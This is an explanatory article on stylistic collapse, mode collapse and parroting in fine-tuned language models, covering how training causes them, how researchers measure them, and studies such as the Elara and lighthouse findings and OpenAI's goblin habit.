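# Stylistic collapse, mode collapse and parroting in fine-tuned language models, and their remedies

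## What are stylistic collapse, mode collapse and parroting?

Stylistic collapse, mode collapse and parroting are three faults in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In stylistic collapse, a model overuses the same words, phrases or structures across unrelated requests. In mode collapse, it keeps giving one or a few answers to a request that has many good ones. In parroting, it repeats its training data or the request word for word when the user wanted something new. Researchers mostly discuss these faults in connection with fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, but at least parroting also occurs in models that have not been fine-tuned. Researchers use the three names loosely, and some call slop what others call mode collapse.

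### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used to pick the next word. Suppose that after the words "The keeper's daughter was called" a model gives Elara a probability of 60%, Mara 30% and Nadia 10%. At temperature 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always picks Elara, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature changes how much the most likely word dominates, but never the order of the candidates.

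A base model learns its probabilities from one task, predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, so it continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

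Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it useful. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For each prompt, training raises the probability of the tokens in its example response. An epoch is one complete pass through the examples, so three epochs of training use each example three times.

The next stage in many training recipes is preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effect as making preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less probable. Direct preference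 optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training lowers the probability of a rejected response even when that response is good.

Pushed far enough, a model could chase high scores into strange or broken text. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model, and charge a cost for moving away from it. The cost is known as the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Its weight is usually written β, and a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. (Some papers define β the other way round, and their values need converting before any comparison.)

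The Allen Institute for AI has published the full record of one such training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model took about 56 days of work, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The rewards in that last stage come largely from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 procedure for SFT, with 2.1 million examples, and for DPO, with 150,000 pairs. Both datasets are small beside the 5.5 trillion tokens of the initial pretraining.

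Developers also don't all apply the training stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published checkpoints of several open models. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, OLMo 2 7B went through DPO first, and one branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model with no SFT. A finding about "the effect of fine-tuning" may therefore apply to only one recipe.

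### Three faults in one storyteller

A model fine-tuned to write short stories shows stylistic collapse if it always names the heroine Elara, whether it is writing a ghost story, a western or a submarine thriller. The evidence comes from comparing its answers to different prompts with what human writers produce.

The overuse of the name "Elara" is a real example. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from Google's Gemma-3-12b and divided the frequency of each word and phrase by its frequency in human text. "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the model's writing. That ratio is so high in large part because the name is rare in human writing, but ordinary words were also heavily overused, with "shimmered" appearing 2,882 times as often as in the human sample.

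Suppose a customer sends the storyteller the same prompt a hundred times and gets the same plot every time, with small changes of wording. This is mode collapse. Calling it a fault requires some idea of how much variety there should be, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) build that into their definition in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They take two independent answers to one fixed prompt and measure how often the two coincide, or how similar they are. If the model's answers coincide more often than answers from the population it should represent, the model shows mode collapse. If they coincide less often, it shows the opposite fault, over-dispersion. Over-dispersion gets much less attention, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han also found it in practice.

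The storyteller would be parroting if it answered a customer's prompt with a story copied word for word from its training set. To do this, the model must have memorised the story, meaning that its weights store the text in a form it can reproduce. A model can memorise a passage without parroting it, because it may go years without receiving a prompt that makes it output the passage.

Each of the three can occur without the others. A model that invents a new plot for every story but names every heroine Elara would show only stylistic collapse. A model that answers "Mexico" whenever someone asks for a Spanish-speaking country has lost about twenty other valid answers, which is mode collapse, even if it uses no stock phrases. A model that answers one prompt with a hundred different stories, each copied exactly from its training data, would be parroting, yet it would score well on any measure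 of variety.

Of the three problems, parroting has the clearest evidence of being distinct from the others. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia-6.9b and prompted the model with the text that preceded each one. With greedy decoding, it completed 13.6% of them exactly. Pythia-6.9b is a base model with no fine-tuning, so parroting requires neither SFT nor preference optimisation.

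Removing stock phrases can even reduce variety. When Paech and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-3-12b to avoid lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused patterns, the patterns became about 80% rarer, but a measure of vocabulary variety fell to between 74% and 91% of its original level. Counting only the overused patterns would have missed this drop. The variety measure counts distinct words and word sequences, so it doesn't show whether the range of plots changed.

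In practice these faults often occur together, and some experiments cannot distinguish them. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories from five prompts that all amounted to "write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elara in 13.1%. They call the whole pattern mode collapse, which is a fair description of repetition across answers to one request. But if a lighthouse also appeared without being asked for in a story about a tax inspector, it would be a stylistic tic. They mention similar behaviour under more complex prompts, but their figures come from the simple ones.

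### Where the names come from

In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, a kind of outcome more common than those around it. "Mode collapse" first described a fault in generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators in which one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the training pictures form several peaks and a faulty generator covers only some of them. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that total collapse onto one image is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator produces several pictures of the same dog from different angles.

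Researchers soon applied the term "mode collapse" to text. *MaskGAN* (2018), which describes a GAN that generates text, reports mode collapse in output such as "It is a very funny film that is very funny". The post *Mysteries of mode collapse* first applied the term to GPT-style models in 2022, describing one that gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Its meaning has since broadened. Hamilton and Mimno define it by a supposed cause, overfitting to a small set of training samples, while Skobelev and colleagues define it only by the output. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* extends it to the recognisable style of chatbot prose.

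The term "stylistic collapse" is recent and rare. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) uses it for a distorted profile of 24 stylistic features, with some overused and others underused. Averaged over 13 models, headers were about 169 times as frequent as in a human-written baseline, while semicolons were only 3% as frequent. Some of that gap is due to genre, because the prompts all asked for expository essays and the baseline was a mixture of document types.

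Most people say "slop" instead, which is a much broader term. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) traces the word from medieval terms for dung and slime to the Cambridge Dictionary, which in June 2025 added a sense for very low-quality internet content, especially when made by AI. Invented academic references and faked photographs of politicians count as slop in that sense. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) breaks slop in writing into several qualities, including formulaic structure, unnatural language and a generic tone. Paech and colleagues use the word only for repetitive phrasing, which is close to stylistic collapse. A claim that some method "reduces slop by 90%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its authors counted as slop.

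"Parroting" has no settled technical meaning. Subramani and colleagues use it for the reproduction of training data. Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, use it for repeating the input. They showed that a "paraphrasing" program that returned each sentence unchanged scored higher than the best published systems on some standard metrics. *Context parroting* (2025) uses the word for forecasting by copying from the data in the prompt. The chatbot version, in which a model answers by reciting the user's prompt, is called prompt echoing.

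These senses of parroting share a symptom but differ in mechanism. A model can recite a training story only if the text is stored in its weights, but it can copy a prompt directly from its context. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026) tested echoing in six small chat models by disabling the internal components that copy earlier text. This almost eliminated echoes, which fell from 4.97% of responses to none in one model. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components had far less effect. Cleaning the training data is therefore a natural remedy for recited stories but a doubtful one for echoed prompts.

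### Model collapse and stochastic parrots

Model collapse is a different problem from mode collapse, despite the similar name. It is the degradation that occurs when successive generations of models train on text written by earlier ones. Rare material disappears first. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) simulated the process with Llama2-7B and found that linguistic diversity declined steadily over repeated rounds of fine-tuning on AI-generated documents, but not on human-written ones. Mode collapse can occur in a single model after one round of training on data written entirely by people.

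The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. It belongs to an argument about whether a language model understands any of what its words mean or only strings them together by probability. A stochastic parrot in this sense could produce sentences that nobody has ever written, so counting copied passages will not settle whether the description fits a model.

### When a narrow output is the aim

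Much of the narrowing from post-training is deliberate. The base model that wandered from George W. Bush to plant varieties produced varied output, but that variety didn't help a user who wanted the name of a president. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds, based on which differences between answers would matter to a user. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows many. A question about how many divisors 196 has should always get the answer nine, though the reasoning may vary. When a user requests a riddle, nearly everything about the response may vary.

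Even for stories, a strong default does limited harm if the model has steerability, the ability to give a different kind of answer when the prompt asks for one. A model that writes about a lighthouse by default but can write a convincing story about a tax inspector when asked has kept most of its range. But a customer who reads one polished story can't see what has been lost. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the fault persists for this reason, because the typical single answer improves and the loss is visible only across a large collection of answers.

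## How can one tell which failure a model has?

Each failure shows up in a different kind of sample. To test for stylistic collapse, a developer gives the model many unrelated prompts and compares how often each phrase occurs with its frequency in human writing. To test for mode collapse, the developer repeats one prompt many times and measures how much the answers differ. To test for parroting, the developer searches the answers for long passages that match the training data or the prompt word for word. Mixing up the samples produces false alarms. For example, a hundred answers to a prompt for a lighthouse story will all contain the word "lighthouse", which is not evidence of stylistic collapse.

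### Counting phrases across prompts

The figures for "Elara" and "shimmered" were overuse ratios, where f is a phrase's frequency:

ρ(phrase) = f(model) / f(human)

Paech and colleagues took human frequencies for single words from the wordfreq database, and for longer phrases from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. They removed very common words before counting phrases, which explains odd-looking entries such as "heart hammered ribs". That phrase was 1,192 times as frequent in Gemma's stories as in the human text.

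A phrase that never occurs in the human text has no ratio, and a very rare one can have an enormous ratio after only a few uses. Reporting the plain frequency too helps, since a phrase that turns up once in a thousand stories is unlikely to bother readers. Phrase counts also don't measure plot, so they would not detect a model that told the same story repeatedly in different words.

### Counting answers to one prompt

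Mode collapse is easiest to measure when answers are short, because two answers then either match or don't. Suppose a user repeatedly requests a setting for a story, and the model answers lighthouse, farm, ship and school 25% of the time each. The collision probability C is the chance that two independent answers coincide. It is the sum of the squared probabilities:

C = Σp² = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25

The inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers, here four. Now suppose fine-tuning moves the model to 85% lighthouse and 5% for each of the others:

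C = 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73

The effective number has dropped to about 1.37. To decide whether that is a fault, Skobelev and colleagues divide by the collision probability of the answers the model ought to give:

R = C(model) / C(target)

With the original even split as the target, R = 0.73 / 0.25 = 2.92. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. The target can also come from people instead of an earlier version of the model. Skobelev and colleagues used people's survey answers and programmers' solutions. If 85% of people would also say "lighthouse" and the rest would split evenly among the other answers, R is 1 and the model has neither failure.

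R compares only how concentrated the answers are. A model that outputs "farm" 85% of the time where people say "lighthouse" 85% of the time also has a ratio of 1, so the answers themselves also need checking. Counting different answers is no safer, because the fine-tuned model still produces all four. The count also depends on the sample size, and ten answers would contain about 2.2 of the four on average. Another version of the effective number, the exponential of the Shannon entropy −Σp ln p, gives rare answers more weight. It would be 1.8 for the fine-tuned model instead of 1.37, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

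### Comparing whole stories

Two long stories almost never match word for word, however alike they are, so their exact collision probability is close to zero. For longer text, Skobelev and colleagues instead use the average similarity of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result then depends on how similarity is defined.

The easiest check is to compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a collection divided by the total number of tokens. This ratio falls as a collection grows, because later text repeats more of what came before, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts of text. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided distinct-n in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* because they had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people. Distinct-n also can't detect when a model repeats one idea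 in different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the variety of wording in Olmo 3 could rise while the variety of meaning fell.

Researchers use embeddings to compare meaning. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The mean embedding distance is the average of one minus this similarity over all pairs of answers.

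Embedding similarity correlates only moderately with human judgements of similarity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and ratings of similarity in form, which includes layout and length, was not statistically significant. Incoherent output can also appear diverse, as Davey and colleagues found with the smallest Gemma 3 models in Japanese and Basque.

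Mean distance also doesn't show how the answers are grouped, since two tight clusters can have the same mean distance as an even spread. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they controlled the number of groups, how evenly the items were divided among them and how far apart the groups were. Mean distance is the most widely used measure, but several others did better on all three, and graph entropy did best overall.

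*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure closer to the effective number of answers. It uses an n-by-n table K of the similarities between each pair of n answers. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, as probabilities do, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy. It equals 1 when all the answers are identical and n when they have nothing in common. If only exact matches count as similar, the fine-tuned model above gets the same 1.8 as before. If the similarities come from embeddings, errors in the embeddings affect the score, so it may count a repeated plot with a new setting and new vocabulary as nearly two stories.

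### Searching for copied text

Searching ordinary outputs for copied text finds only the passages that the sampled prompts happened to trigger. Developers who have the training file can test for memorisation more directly. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, gave models the first 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a passage from the fine-tuning data and let them continue with greedy decoding. They counted a passage as memorised if the output contained the next 20 tokens of the passage exactly. They used no openings shorter than 12 tokens because those often occur in more than one text.

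An exact-match test does not count a 20-word passage as copied if the model changes only the tenth word, although 11 of the passage's 16 five-word sequences remain intact. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore also compute an n-gram memorisation score, the share of 4-, 5- and 6-grams that the model's continuation has in common with the true one, in any order. This score detects partial copying, but neither measure detects a story retold in new words. To test for prompt echoing, developers run the same kind of search against the prompt.

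### Why good answers can hide the loss

Quality scores for single answers can miss mode collapse, because each answer can be good even when they are all alike. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the base version of Olmo 3 7B with those from two post-trained versions. An AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons, but the mean embedding distance between stories for the same prompt had fallen by 63%. Accuracy scores can miss mode collapse too. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of outputs fell 6.5-fold.

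Most benchmarks would miss such a change. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 benchmark papers and found that over 90% judged models on a single or best answer. Its benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many answers, 100 curated by hand and 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names counts as a repeat. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs applies this test. It agreed with people on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix.

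The benchmark reports the number of distinct answers out of ten and a utility score that includes quality. The utility score assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of requesting another. A reward model's rating, converted to a scale from 1 to 10, supplies the value u of each new answer, and a repeat is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × uᵢ

A model that gave one perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would have a utility of 2.24 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was 2.36, with 1.76 distinct answers on average. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.27. Small models were more varied, but not always more useful. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models, 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, while Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66 and had the highest utility, 4.63. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100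 curated prompts. Although they all came from one institution, their answers were more varied than those of most models.

### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition within and between models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, chose 100 of them and sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose descriptions of an iPhone case shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average.

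These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, and the revised paper acknowledges that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) derives a better baseline from the same data. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first looked.

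Their data also show why embeddings are a poor test for stylistic collapse. Answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so any house style barely affected the embeddings.

Neither team had a human baseline. Davey and colleagues supplied one for 390 other prompts in 13 languages, using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. Average similarity was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but length doesn't explain the gap between a single model and people. On two other similarity measures, cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed that gap.

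Models from different companies resemble each other more in subject matter than in wording. Qiu and colleagues tested 18 models on a scale where 1 means that different models' answers are as similar as answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more similar than random pairs. The models scored 0.905 on embedding similarity but only 0.341 on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Within five model families, releases from 2024 to 2026 became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models grew further apart on 14 of 21.

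*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the broadest source of scores for current models, and it does not use embeddings. Parikh ran 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each on 105 models and allowed one word per answer. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers about trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older survey. Across 14 categories, with one vote per model, the effective number of distinct answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is only approximate because the human data came from US undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could.

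Parikh also gives each model a surprisal score, the average −log₂ probability of its answers among all the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional at 1.00. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.35 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 was the most unusual at 5.30. The score measures agreement with other models, so a high value doesn't rule out mode collapse. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 partly because it named gouda as its cheese where most models named cheddar, but it chose gouda all eight times.

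## Where do a model's stock phrases come from?

Post-training causes at least some of a model's stock phrases. A reward that slightly favours one word can make that word common in all kinds of answers, and OpenAI has traced one habit to such a reward. Most stock phrases have no such explanation yet. Researchers disagree about how much of the chatbot style comes from fine-tuning and how much is already in base models.

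### What current models overuse

Paech and colleagues found that, besides "Elara" and "heart hammered ribs", Gemma-3-12b overused "voice trembling slightly", at 731 times the human rate, and "felt profound sense", at 550 times. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had similarly high ratios. Sentence patterns have lower ratios because people use them too. For example, "It's not X, it's Y" was 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing.

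A model's list of overused words and phrases is called its slop fingerprint. Paech and colleagues, who compiled these lists to suppress the phrases, found that fingerprints were similar within a model family but differed between families. This suggests that the phrases come from data or methods that a family shares, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

Character names are the easiest habit to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the names had been drawn evenly from a pool of about 14. The favourite names differed between models and between languages, and turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

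The most famous chatbot words have become rarer. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a study from the software company Slashy, gave 18 recent models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, up to ten times each. In emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat alike, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. But many models kept starting their answers the same way. On a scale from 0 (no two answers to a task share their first five words) to 100 (they all do), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24.8, Claude Fable 5 scored 65.8 and Mistral Large scored 91.2. Ignoring greetings and headings lowered the scores by less than nine points. Repeating an opening across answers to one prompt is strictly a form of mode collapse, but it shows that a model can drop the notorious words and still sound formulaic.

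All 18 models also used a more varied vocabulary within each text than the human writers did. *SlopBench* compared the models' texts with old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, some very short, which may explain part of the gap. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found the opposite across whole collections of about eight million words each, with 122,758 different words in the human text and 46,260 in the model text. Both results can be true because a model can use many different words in one answer and then repeat them in the next.

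How overused a feature looks also depends on the human text chosen for comparison. In *SlopBench*, where the human text included tweets, people used at most 0.041 em dashes per 1,000 words, and every model used far more. The digital marketing agency Graphite instead compared models with web articles on the same topics and found that Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people, at 2.92 per 1,000 words.

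Graphite has published the broadest figures for the newest models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 from nine models and found nearly 13,000 "tells", which are words, phrases and patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. About 65% were unique to one model family. GPT-6 Astra had around 3,700, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models shared only 45% of the tells found in either. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a later count of 2,548 tells for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5, so models seem to gain new tells about as fast as they lose old ones.

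These figures come from a single prompt and one agency's choice of articles, and there is little to check them against. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one odd habit developed. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time. Use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the source.

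ChatGPT users could select a personality, and one option, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The instructions explain some of the whimsy, but OpenAI had also trained the model to follow them by rewarding responses that suited the personality. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which nobody had intended.

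Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. This is a reasonable reading, but a comparison run without the reward would have been a stronger test, and the company doesn't report one.

Reusing a model's output as training data can make such a habit permanent:

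1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain "goblin".
2. The model produces the word more often during training.
3. Developers include some of those responses in the data for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next model learns the word by imitation, even if nobody rewards it any more.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

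OpenAI tried four fixes. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex's built-in prompt telling the model to avoid goblins. Retiring the personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, despite never having a Nerdy option, so removing the original trigger was not enough. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of the other three fixes.

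A reward that scores one response at a time can't detect such a habit, for the same reason that quality scores for single answers miss mode collapse.

Rewards can also change a model's grammar. English often allows two ways of expressing the same meaning, such as "the house that they built" and "the house they built". Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, fine-tuned a model on a task with a penalty for long outputs. The model learned to save tokens by choosing shorter constructions, even where this made its language less like a person's. As with the goblins, the preference spread, and the model also favoured the shorter option in constructions that had not been part of the training. Here, though, the researchers had introduced the pressure to be brief themselves.

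### Elias the lighthouse keeper

OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and data, but outside researchers can do something similar only for models with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Hamilton and Mimno searched that data for the origin of the lighthouse stories. They first identified 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the generated stories.

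These words are not especially common in human fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 times in contemporary novels and 4.0 times in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The rate in the stories used for post-training was 52.7, well above the rate in novels, but the rate in the models' output was still 46 times as high. "Lighthouse" was about 300 times as common in the output as in the post-training stories.

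Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (3.8%) included at least one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preferred responses used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, although the later stages contained far fewer stories.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite this as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to 3,053 training stories, but that overstates the result. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain their dominance in the output, and they did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether Elias would disappear. The count of 3,053 is also too inclusive. "Baker" and "mayor" are among the 11 words, so a story about a small-town mayor would qualify even without a lighthouse.

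However, comparing overall frequencies may understate the effect of imitation. The generated stories answered bare requests such as "Write a story", while many of the training stories were fan fiction about particular games and cartoons. A model given a bare request probably draws most heavily on training examples with similar requests. If lighthouses were common in those examples, a few stories could have a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno divided the stories by dataset and training stage, but not by how open the request was.

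They propose a different explanation. Much of the other fiction in the post-training data involves copyrighted characters or adult content, which developers train models to avoid. Perhaps models default to the lighthouse keeper because they are avoiding anything risky. They leave this idea for future work. Any explanation would also have to account for why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the same stories, and their training data is not public.

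### Does fine-tuning make the style worse?

Mahapatra argues that it doesn't, at least for the general style of chatbot essays, with its headers, bullet points and "in conclusion". Mahapatra attributes this style to two causes.

The first source is context shift. A training corpus contains many kinds of documents, but people mostly ask chatbots to explain things. Suppose 2% of the corpus consists of explanatory articles, 40% of those articles have headers, and no other documents do. Headers then appear in 0.8% of all documents. A model that imitates explanatory articles perfectly will still use headers in 40% of its explanations, 50 times the rate in the corpus.

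The second mechanism is self-reinforcing structure. Because each token depends on the text so far, a small early choice can commit a model to a pattern. After "1." it will very probably write "2.", and one header makes another more likely, but a semicolon has little effect on what follows. This difference would explain why headers and lists multiply in long answers while semicolons do not. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Mahapatra acknowledges that no causal test has confirmed either.

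The claim about fine-tuning rests on four pairs of base and tuned models. For each model, Mahapatra averaged the overuse ratios of the 24 stylistic features.

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

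A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really no effect. All four p-values are above 0.25, so the test did not detect a difference, but this does not show that there is none. To show that the models are equivalent, one would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 20%, and show that the true change lies within it. These data are far from showing this, since the average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs.

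The test was weak because a few features dominate the averages. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,097 times as often as the baseline, so headers alone contribute about 87 points to its average of 104.6. With values that uneven, even a 13-fold increase can fail to reach significance. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned model is version 0.2. All the prompts asked for expository essays, so the results may not apply to fiction or conversation.

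Some base models already use chatbot stock phrases heavily. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ratio for "delve into" of the 13 models, at about 178 times the baseline. Recent base models may have learned such phrases from chatbot text on the web. Pythia-410m, whose training data predates ChatGPT, had an average ratio of only 1.13, though it was also the smallest model in the comparison. Mahapatra therefore tries to fix the problem in pretraining, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards more evenly spread probabilities.

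Clark and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They studied features that make text hard to read, such as unusual word pairs, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and objects that "swallow" or "bite" things. To separate style from subject matter, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a feature became rarer after translation, the model had chosen it over a more ordinary alternative. In the Olmo 3 7B family, these effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model, which matched leading commercial models.

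Machine translation tends to replace rare wording with common wording, so almost any text would probably lose some of these features. But that can't easily explain why the losses differed among three related models. The result comes from one model family and concerns different features from the headers and lists that Mahapatra measured, so both findings could be correct. Still, this result contradicts any general claim that post-training doesn't affect style.

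Differences between versions of commercial models also suggest that training plays a part. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features. Both models had received the same requests, so context shift alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic must have changed something in training, though not necessarily in post-training.

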